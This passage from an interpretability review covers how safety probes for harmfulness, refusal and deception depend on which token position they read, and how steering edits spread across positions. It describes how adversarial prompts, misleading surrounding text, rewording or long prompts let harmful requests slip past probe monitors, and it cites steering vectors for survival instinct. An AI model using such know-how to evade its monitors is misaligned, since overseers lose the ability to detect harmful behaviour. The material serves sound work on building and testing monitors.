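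But both earlier papers found no true outliers in DINOv2-small, and Varma and colleagues used layer 8 of that model. They selected the longest 2.37% of patch states, so they were probably comparing registers with fairly ordinary patches. This would explain why the features described local texture and why removing them had so little effect.

The large drop for registers is not good evidence that the model needs their high-level concepts, either, because removing the five least active features caused nearly the same drop, 47.05%. Varma and colleagues attribute the drop to a general failure that occurs once too much of the register system is disturbed. When they replaced one register with an average state, almost nothing changed, but replacing a second lowered similarity by about 0.5. In the earlier experiment, averaging all four registers left accuracy intact. These results are hard to reconcile,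 but the two experiments measured different outcomes and may have computed the averages differently.

### What carries over to language models

In both vision and language transformers, a feed-forward block produces huge activations at a few positions, which then attract attention. An added token can take over this role in language models too. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found that a GPT-2 model trained with an extra sink token still developed massive activations, but a model trained with a learned key and value in each attention head instead did not. All versions performed equally well. This supports the idea that such positions often act as a bias.

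The long states in Llama-2-7B and DINOv2 differ in some details. In Llama-2-7B, they form abruptly. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann found in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) that they also point in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them. In DINOv2, they are scattered over the image, grow gradually and change direction between layers. The contrast in timing is less sharp in light of Jiang and colleagues' results, which traced the outliers in each of their two main models to a single feed-forward block.

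The finding about global information depends on bidirectional attention, which lets an outlier patch draw on the whole image. In a causal language model, a sink at the first position can't summarise the text, and a later delimiter can summarise only what came before it.

Wang and colleagues suspect that causal attention helps produce the very long states, because they didn't see them in models like BERT. But causal attention isn't necessary, since vision transformers produce such states without it. In text models with bidirectional attention, sinks can move, as outlier patches do. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* reports that these sinks often fall on meaningful or structural tokens, but doesn't establish what information they store.

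Images are also more redundant than text. A patch of sky looks much like the patches around it, so a model can overwrite it and lose little information. If a model overwrites "not" or "John" in a text, the neighbouring words usually can't replace it. We therefore can't use the figure of about 2% for outlier patches to estimate how many positions in a text have lost the meaning of their tokens.

The training objective also matters. MAE, a vision transformer trained to reconstruct missing pixels, has no massive activations at individual patches, perhaps because it has to preserve local detail. But DINOv2's training also rewards predicting hidden patches, and its large models still have outliers. In language models, next-token prediction further encourages replacing the input at every position, so ordinary positions may lose the meaning of their input tokens without becoming outliers.

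In models that combine images and text, outliers from the image encoder can distort attention in the language model that receives its output. Jiang and colleagues found that a test-time register in the encoder removed this distortion and left the average benchmark score unchanged at 46.2. The language model itself can also create sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with the same image encoder but different language models. Sinks received 2% of the attention to the image in one model and 24% in the other.

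They removed such sinks by editing the keys of the affected image tokens. In four models with full attention, the freed attention went back to the sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of images where the most-attended patch was on the object in question rose from 0% to 47%. The original attention map had highlighted patches that hardly affected the answer. Gemma 4 was an exception, because in most of its layers the question tokens can't attend to the text sink. Its image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and contributed much of the attention output in those layers.

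Registers can also store information that a model needs, if training requires it. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that writes in chunks and uses registers to carry information across a context reset. It solved 46.4% of a set of school maths problems with its registers intact. Replacing their contents with random vectors of the same length reduced this to 32.7%, and resetting them to their initial values reduced it to 21.5%. In a model that had learned arithmetic this way, the registers appeared to store the running total.

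## Safety probes: how the result depends on the position read

Safety probes use a model's hidden states to estimate, for example, whether a prompt is harmful or a response is deceptive. The result can change if the probe reads the state just a few tokens later. When a chat model answers a harmful request, the state at the last word of the request tends to resemble those of other harmful requests, while the state a few tokens later tends to resemble those of harmless ones.

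### Training and scoring a linear probe

Researchers first collect examples with and without the property, run the model on them and record the hidden states at a chosen layer. A linear probe then gives each state h the score

score(h) = w · h + b

Here w is a direction and b is a constant. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways of finding w. Logistic regression fits the direction that best separates examples with the property from examples without it. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average state of the second group from that of the first.

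Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging conversations, and even a good ranking can produce many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 87% of harmful conversations and falsely flags 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, it would catch 87 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

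Researchers can read a single position or combine the scores from several, which they call pooling. Suppose a probe gives five tokens the scores −1, −1, 5, −1 and −1. The six rules compared in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) would produce very different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Last token | −1 |
| Mean | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 5 |
| Average with weights that grow exponentially with the score (softmax) | 4.9 |
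| Average with learned weights (attention), if the third token gets half the weight | 2 |
| Highest average of any two neighbouring tokens (rolling mean) | 2 |

For a linear probe, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average state, so the extreme states of attention sinks can distort the mean. The same isn't true of taking a maximum, so the order of operations matters. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that, in tests on detecting false answers, taking the maximum of the raw states did worse than averaging them in nine of 12 settings. When a small network first turned each token's state into learned features, the maximum did better in all 12.

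The best rule also depends on where in the text the evidence appears. Bajwa and Poesio tested five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three probes that used every token recognised high-stakes conversations, such as those about a medical emergency, with AUROCs of 0.737 to 0.774 on real data, while the two last-token probes reached about 0.69. A last-token probe was best at detecting sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim), at 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes were worst. The sycophantic and candid replies used the same sentence pattern and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

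*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for reading token positions on 17 general concepts, such as academic tone, in three models. Reading the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.764, against 0.780 for the best rule. The gap was larger on six concepts of medium difficulty (0.042 to 0.113), which means the best rule had almost no average advantage on the other eleven. Reading the first token was among the worst choices, as expected in causal models.

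### Harmfulness and refusal a few tokens apart

Chat models receive a user's message inside a chat template, fixed text that marks where each turn begins and ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token after it. Both positions can draw on the whole instruction, so causal order can't explain a difference between them. The researchers made the comparison because they had found that models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens after the instruction.

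Harmful requests are usually refused and harmless ones accepted, which makes it hard to tell whether a state encodes harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the exceptions. They worked with chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and computed the centres of two clusters of states, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to:

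| Instruction | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The states therefore tend to cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. Labeling each state by its input token would miss both patterns, because the last word of a harmful instruction may be harmless in itself and the template token is the same in every prompt.

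The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. But in steering tests, adding either direction to the states of a harmless instruction made the models refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions have different meanings.

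Zhao and colleagues separated them by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Their examples show the following pattern:

| Request in the question | Answer without steering | Change | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | No |
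| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The second row is weak evidence by itself, because "No" is both the correct answer and a common word in refusals. The last row is more informative, because adding the refusal direction should have left "Certainly" in place if that direction represented harmfulness. The change to "No" suggests that the direction makes refusal words more likely whatever the question is.

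Zhao and colleagues then built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the cluster that its state at the last instruction token falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 17.8%. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two were roughly comparable on the other tests. Latent Guard also kept working after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, because this training barely changed the states at the last instruction token.

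### Harmfulness during the response

A detector that reads only the prompt can miss harm that becomes visible later. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to the first 32 tokens of the response. They averaged the states over these tokens and computed two more directions, one from harmful and harmless responses and one from refusals and harmful responses.

In layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the response were similar, as were the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles. In layer 12, all four directions overlapped heavily, so a probe could hardly separate harmfulness from refusal at either position. The general structure appeared in five model families.

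Chua and colleagues also studied three kinds of adversarial prompt that had led models to give harmful answers. For two of them, the state at the end of the instruction showed no sign of harmfulness, so a detector like Latent Guard would probably miss them. A harmfulness signal appeared during the response for all three, though it was weaker for one. This limits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some adversarial prompts suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal intact.

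The results from response tokens have two weaknesses. The responses contain harmful text, so the direction may partly detect their words. Chua and colleagues also read each kind of prompt at the response token where its signal was strongest, so a monitor that has to choose its positions in advance would probably find a weaker signal.

### Deception probes and the system prompt

Deception is harder to label because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on its context. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose method Bajwa and Poesio adopt, trained probes on pairs of examples with identical responses but different system prompts. One prompt tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive. Each response is a true statement cut off before the end, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".

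The probe reads only the response because the system prompt contains the label, but attention can still carry the label into the response. Only the system prompt differs between the two examples, so attention must carry some information from it to "Pluto", and this can include the word "deceptive". A probe trained on these pairs may therefore detect an instruction to deceive instead of deception.

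Other test data can help distinguish the two. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the original probe on Llama-3.3-70B, using logistic regression at layer 22. On role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.963. With a threshold that falsely flags 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers. Each scenario has an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question under the same system prompt, so the system prompt can't account for this result.

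The evidence for smaller models is weaker. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.706 on the role-playing scenarios. The same probe scored above 0.95 on another test set, where the answers were identical and only the system prompt differed. A difference-of-means probe scored highest on that set, at 0.992. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model represents deception more clearly, but their results could also mean that the probe mostly detects the instruction.

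Censored Chinese models provide a more realistic test because they sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions without being told to deceive. In Qwen3-32B, a deception probe flagged 85.7% of untruthful responses but also 43.0% of truthful ones. If both kinds were equally common, the probe would be right 71.3% of the time. By the same measure, prompting the model to classify the responses was 86.3% accurate.

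### Errors at the exact answer

Probes often detect factual mistakes best at the tokens of the answer itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four Mistral and Llama 3 models answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They define exact answer tokens as those whose change would alter whether the response is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

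The probe's performance depended strongly on the position:

| Position read | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The figures are AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions. The signal was already strong just after the question, weakened as the response began, peaked at the answer and rose again near the end. The early signal may reflect how likely the model is to answer that kind of question correctly, since it can't depend on which answer the model later gives.

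This is fairly good evidence for a modified persistence assumption: the state at "Hartford" is still about Hartford but also contains information about whether Hartford is the right answer. But a probe at this position may also read the answer itself. If some answers are correct more often than others, the probe could do well by learning which ones. Researchers could check this by comparing correct and incorrect uses of the same answer.

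Finding the exact answer also takes extra work. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses GPT-4o to locate it, with 96.62% accuracy, and drops examples where this fails. A deployed monitor would need a way to handle those examples. Orgad and colleagues found that even at the best position, probes trained on one task often failed on tasks that need different skills, so choosing the right position doesn't produce a general detector of falsehood.

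### Pooling over very long prompts

Production monitors can't rely on another model to find the important tokens in every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. They trained most of the paper's probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request appears before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

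A mean fails on such prompts because the other tokens far outnumber those of the harmful request. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is −0.4. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

Learned attention delays dilution in longer prompts but doesn't prevent it. Suppose ten important tokens each get about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they receive 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 3% in one of 900,000. Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

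The measured results show the same trade-off:

| Rule | Missed, short harmful prompts | Missed, long harmful prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of the maximums from several learned scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
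| Learned attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe has no false alarms and many misses on long prompts, although they describe its problem there as too many alarms.

The researchers selected the probe that averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. The window is short enough that the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute the signal, and a single unusual token has less influence than it would if the probe took the highest single-token score. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. All of these figures depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose using short prompts and a measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses.

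Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also makes a prediction at every token. Smoothing the scores and giving some tokens more weight during training worked better together than either alone. In both systems, the probe can respond to a short harmful passage without depending on one particular token.

### When the information is at another position

A probe can fail because the model stores the relevant information somewhere else. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on the final token of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by misleading text. The harmless test prompts were chosen to sound unsafe:

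| Prompts flagged as harmful | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests alone | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in misleading text | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts. In all of them, the same probe detected harm at the request's own tokens. The information about harm therefore seems to have been present at those tokens but not to have reached the final position in a form the probe could use.

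However, every harmless test prompt also had at least one position that scored above the threshold. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores at other positions may not mean the same thing. A high score at the request is therefore weak evidence unless comparable harmless words score lower.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Doda trained a model on the sequence of states across the user's message. The model compares how likely that sequence is for a typical harmful prompt and for a typical harmless one. It detected 97.0 to 98.1% of the harmful requests in misleading text and flagged 6.0 to 15.0% of the harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts didn't contain similar misleading text, so the model may have responded partly to that text's unusual format or length.

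A good control would put harmless requests in the same surrounding text and train a separate probe at each position. If a probe at the request can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and one at the final token can't, the difference is due to position. Patching could then test whether the model uses the information at the request, as the intervention experiments did for commas and other summary positions.

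Zhao and colleagues' results suggest one reason why probing the final token fails. If that token belongs to the chat template, its state may mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A probe trained on ordinary prompts could learn to detect refusal instead of harmfulness, because the two almost always occur together in those prompts. It would then miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the most important ones to catch.

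### When the probe learns words instead of the concept

A probe can also fail because the input token is still too easy to identify from the state. Bajwa and Poesio note that Marks and Tegmark probe for a statement's truth just after its last word, because that word's identity can dominate the state at its own position. If all the true training statements ended in "Paris" and all the false ones in "Rome", a probe at the last word could get a perfect score by distinguishing the two words, without detecting truth.

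Reading a later position doesn't necessarily help, because attention can carry information about the words there too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's state to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but on harmful prompts from other datasets, the accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to between 29 and 42%.

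They tested for shortcuts in three ways:

- A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without using a language model, reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the original datasets.
- They replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. For one dataset, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% of these harmless prompts correctly, a false-alarm rate of 79.4%.
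- When they also changed the phrasing of these prompts, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

The probe had therefore learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. It also relied on certain words, since probes flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The models classified prompts with over 96% accuracy when Wang and colleagues asked them directly, so the probes' failures can't be due to missing information in the models.

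These results reflect the training data as much as the probes. Wang and colleagues took harmful prompts from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another, so phrasing reliably distinguished the two during training. Training on pairs of prompts that share their wording and differ only in harmfulness would give a probe less opportunity to rely on phrasing.

An untrained model is another useful control, because it has learned nothing about harmfulness but its states still contain the words. Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 stages of training of OLMo 3 7B. Near the start, the directions already had AUROCs of about 0.9 or higher, but these fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning. By the end of training, the AUROCs on reworded prompts were high too, which suggests that the finished model's states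 support more than matching words. The study was exploratory, and its results varied sharply between some training stages.

### When a position changes its role

Even a probe that detects the right property can fail if the position it reads has a different role in deployment than in training. Suppose a developer trains a probe on the final prompt token and later adds a line to the chat template that tells the model to reason first. The probe still reads the final token, but the model may now decide to refuse after that token instead of before it.

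The evidence for this failure is indirect. Removing template tokens reduced refusals in Zhao and colleagues' models, which shows that the template affects the computation as well as the formatting. Doda's probes became unusable at positions other than the one they were trained on. Neither result shows how much accuracy a probe loses when only the template changes.

Pooled scores can also depend on the template's length. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens belonged to the template and were identical in both groups, so Bajwa and Poesio excluded them. If they had kept them, and template tokens scored 0 while the others averaged 2, the mean would be 0.94. Doubling the template's length would lower the mean to 0.61 without any change to the user's message, and a probe with a threshold of 0.8 would no longer flag the conversation.

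To test whether a template change affects a probe, a developer can run the same labelled prompts under the old and new templates without changing the probe or its threshold. If accuracy drops, the developer can train a new probe at the same position. A new probe that works would show that the information is still there but in a different form. Otherwise, there is reason to try other positions. The long-prompt results for Gemini show why these tests also need to vary prompt length.

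### What held-out accuracy can support

A developer might reply that if a probe is accurate on held-out data at the position where the monitor will use it, it doesn't matter whether the state there still represents its input token. For example, a template token can be a good place to detect refusal even though the token itself has nothing to do with refusal.

This reply is correct for a claim about detection rates, as long as the held-out data resemble real use in their template, length and mix of conversations. It doesn't support several claims that researchers may want to make from the same probe:

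| Claim | What it also requires |
|---|---|
| The model represents harmfulness or deception, rather than associated words | Reworded prompts, harmless prompts with the same phrasing and an untrained model |
| The highlighted word is the source of the signal | Changing that word, or tracing where the information came from |
| The model uses this information when it responds | An intervention on the states |
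| The property is absent because the score is low | Probes at other positions and layers, and examples where the property is known to be present |

Software that colours each token by its probe score, as Bajwa and Poesio's interface does, makes it easy to mistake the token where the probe found a signal for the source of that signal. If a comma after a lie gets a high score, the probe may be reading information about the whole clause. Treating the comma as the source would again assume that positions keep the meaning of their input tokens.

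The last claim matters most when a developer uses a probe to argue that a model is safe. A low deception score at one position doesn't rule out a strong signal at another, as the exact-answer results show for factual errors. It also doesn't rule out a kind of deception that was missing from the probe's training data, and reading a different position can't correct for that.

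## Steering: how an edit at one position spreads

Editing the hidden state at one position also changes the states at later positions, which in turn change the text the model generates. A change in behaviour after editing the state at a word is therefore weak evidence that the model represents that behaviour at that word.

Steering replaces a hidden state with a shifted one:

h(t, l) → h(t, l) + αv

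Here v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Researchers usually compute v from the states at one layer, using the same difference-of-means method as for some probes.

They must choose positions twice, once to measure v and once to add it, and the two choices need not match. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, measures its vectors on prompts alone but adds them to the prompt and the next three generated tokens.

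### How the edit travels

Suppose a model reads "John hates parties" and a researcher adds v to the state at "hates". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each later layer has one head that copies states unchanged, and each position divides its attention equally among the positions before it. "John" has none before it, so it attends to itself. Ignoring the feed-forward blocks and rescaling, the states contain these amounts of v:

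| | John | hates | parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the edit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One layer later | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two layers later | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The residual stream keeps v at "hates", and causal attention prevents v from reaching "John". After two layers, "parties" contains as much of v as "hates" does. In a real model, the heads also transform v as they copy it, and the feed-forward blocks respond to the altered states.

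The edit can also redirect attention, because it changes the key at "hates". If this raises the weight that "parties" gives to "hates" from 1/2 to 3/4, the weight on "John" falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The state at "parties" then receives less information about John, although the state at "John" hasn't changed.

The effect continues into the generated text through the cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier positions. An edit after layer 10 changes the cached keys and values at "hates" from layer 11 onwards and those at "parties" from layer 12 onwards. Every generated token can attend to both. An edit after the last layer can affect later positions only by changing which token the model generates.

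In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) directly changed the cached keys and values at one prompt position, in every layer, before the model generated anything. They derived the steering vectors from the difference between examples with step-by-step reasoning and examples with only an answer. This one edit increased the average length of Llama-3.2-3B's answers from 160 to 285 tokens.

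They also made vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested them on 20 questions with a much smaller model. The intended style appeared in 90 to 95% of answers for three of the styles, but in only 35% and 15% for the other two.

Keys are harder to edit than values. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), changing both at full strength reduced the text's coherence to 27%, so the researchers edited only the values. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so a vector taken from keys at one position may not fit another. Belitsky and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring and adding their vectors at corresponding places in the prompt and changing the keys only slightly.

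An edit can also persist through the words the model generates. If it makes the model begin with "Sorry", that word becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, acknowledge that their steering experiments don't separate this effect from that of the altered states. An experiment could separate them by restoring the original cache but keeping the steered opening words, then doing the reverse.

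### Where the vector comes from

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal vector in 13 chat models. For each model, they compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They chose the vector that best controlled refusal on separate prompts without changing much else. When they added it at all positions in the layer it came from, the models refused even harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga.

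The best position for measuring the vector varies between models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used the same method on three newer models. The best vector came from the last prompt position in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from last in Qwen3-8B. The position matters because the probe results suggest that a vector measured at the end of the instruction may represent harmfulness instead of refusal.

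Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, measures v at the answer to a multiple-choice question. The two prompts in each pair are identical except for the final letter, "A" or "B", and only one of the letters stands for the behaviour. The researchers average the differences over many pairs and add the result at every position after the user's prompt. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probabilities of the answer that showed the behaviour were:

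| Behaviour | v subtracted | No steering | v added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The persistence of the input token is a problem here. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the states by whether the letter was "A" or "B", but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. If "A" always stood for the behaviour, v would partly encode the difference between the letters. Using each letter equally often for the behaviour makes this difference cancel in the average.

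*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) addresses the same problem in ordinary text. It pairs each state from the positive examples with the most similar state from the negative ones before subtracting one from the other. If the paired states come from similar tokens, much of the token information cancels.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to represent character traits such as sycophancy. They used instructions that encourage or suppress a trait and averaged the model's states over all tokens of each response. Averaging makes the vector less dependent on any one word, but it loses information about where in the response the trait was strongest.

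### Steering one position or all of them

Adding v at every position has a simple effect on attention. A head's weights add up to one, so if they stay fixed and we ignore rescaling, its output at position t becomes:

sum over s of weight(t, s) × W × (state at s + αv) = ordinary output + αWv

The added term does not depend on the weights. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses this to explain steering just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the effect through attention was the same as adding a fixed vector afterwards.

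If the researcher steers only position j, the added term is weight(t, j) × αWv. Its size now depends on how much attention each later position gives to j. Zhu and Zhu derive how strong a single edit must be to replace edits of strength λ at several positions:

strength at j = λ × (total attention weight on all the steered positions) / (weight on j)

If a later position gives 10% of its attention to each of five steered positions, an edit at only one of them has to be five times as strong to have the same effect there. Another later position may distribute its attention differently and need a different strength, so a single edit can't exactly match the effect of all five at every later position.

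Zhu and Zhu also prove that, under mild conditions, editing the key and value at one existing position can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. The edited key and value contribute what the two tokens' keys and values would have contributed together. After such an edit to "parties", the head would produce the same output as if another word followed "parties". But the proof covers only one head in one layer and holds the other states fixed.

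Cheng and colleagues steered all positions and tested which part of attention mattered. Freezing the attention weights at their unsteered values weakened refusal steering by 8.83% on average, while freezing the value vectors weakened it by 64%. We would expect this if the steering vector v shifts all the keys in a similar way, since adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the weights unchanged. The result may not hold for an edit at one position, which changes that position's key relative to the others.

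Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, compared several choices of position directly. They trained vectors to make answers mention a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using prompts that averaged 13 to 21 tokens. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept. The overall score also takes account of fluency and relevance to the instruction:

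| Steered positions | Gemma2-9B: concept / overall | Qwen2.5-32B: concept / overall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 1.17 / 0.86 | 1.27 / 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 1.41 / 0.71 | 1.58 / 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 1.03 / 0.77 | 1.24 / 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 1.14 / 0.92 | 1.33 / 1.16 |

Adding v at the last four tokens worked better than adding it at the first four. The later states can draw on nearly the whole instruction, whereas the first position is often an attention sink whose state vector is so long that adding v barely changes its direction. But Bao and colleagues trained separate vectors for each choice of positions and reported the best scores from a search over ten concepts, so the table doesn't compare the same vector at different positions, and small differences may be due to chance.

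Steering at every position damaged other abilities much more than steering at four. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97.0% of a set of school maths problems without steering, 78.2% with steering at four prompt tokens and 6.6% with steering throughout the prompt and response. These prompts had about 1,000 tokens, which made it harder for four edited positions to influence the answer in smaller models. Gemma2-2B's overall steering score was 0.36 with four positions and 0.66 with all of them. Qwen2.5-32B still scored higher with four positions, at 1.04 compared with 0.75.

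Zhu and Zhu steered four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with ordinary difference-of-means vectors. Starting at the last prompt token, they steered one token, five tokens or the whole response. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment and politeness, and formatting maths answers in two ways. Steering one position often had much of the effect of steering every position and reduced accuracy less. Steering five positions gave stronger control but reduced accuracy somewhat more than steering one. A short edit could change the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

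This seems to contradict Bao and colleagues, who say that vectors designed for the whole sequence can't simply be reused on a few prompt tokens, because the strength needs adjusting and the best directions differ. Zhu and Zhu did adjust the strength for each duration, and their vectors worked, though they may not have been the best ones for a short edit.

Written instructions don't affect all positions equally either. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared the states for the same response with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction changed the states at some tokens strongly and at others hardly at all. They therefore trained a small function to set the steering strength at each position from the state there:

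strength at t = α × max(0, w · h(t, l) + b)

This outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. Panickssery and colleagues had already suggested that steering fewer, better-chosen positions might allow stronger edits without making the text worse.

### Storage and the best place to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* used 652 facts that GPT-J knew to test whether a fact is best edited where the model stores it. The main editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer. For each fact, the researchers compared an edit's success at a layer with the causal tracing effect at that layer.

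Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. A plausible explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream.

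This comparison is between layers, though, so it provides little evidence about token positions. For each layer, the researchers used the largest tracing effect at any token. They also note that ROME works better on average when it targets the last token of the subject's name, where tracing effects are strong. So tracing may help a researcher choose the position, even though it doesn't help them choose the layer. Comparing positions fact by fact would give stronger evidence, because an average can hide facts for which another position works better.

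### When steering depends on persistence

Steering depends on the persistence assumption when the aim is to change how the model understands one particular word. Suppose a model reads "John hates parties, Mary loves them", and a researcher adds a "likes parties" vector at "John" to change only John's attitude. This assumes that later positions treat information at "John" as information about John. If the model instead gets his attitude from the comma after "parties", his original attitude may still be encoded there and outweigh the edit.

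Attention may also carry v from "John" to "Mary" and to the end of the text, so the researcher has to ask the model about both people. If the edit also makes the answer about Mary more positive, it has probably changed the sentiment of the whole passage and not just the model's information about John. Adding the same vector at other positions would show whether the effect depends on making the edit at "John".

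When a name has several tokens, the researcher also has to choose which one to edit. ROME's results favour the last token, such as "le" in "Space Needle". This choice relies on the modified persistence assumption that the state at that token is about the whole name.

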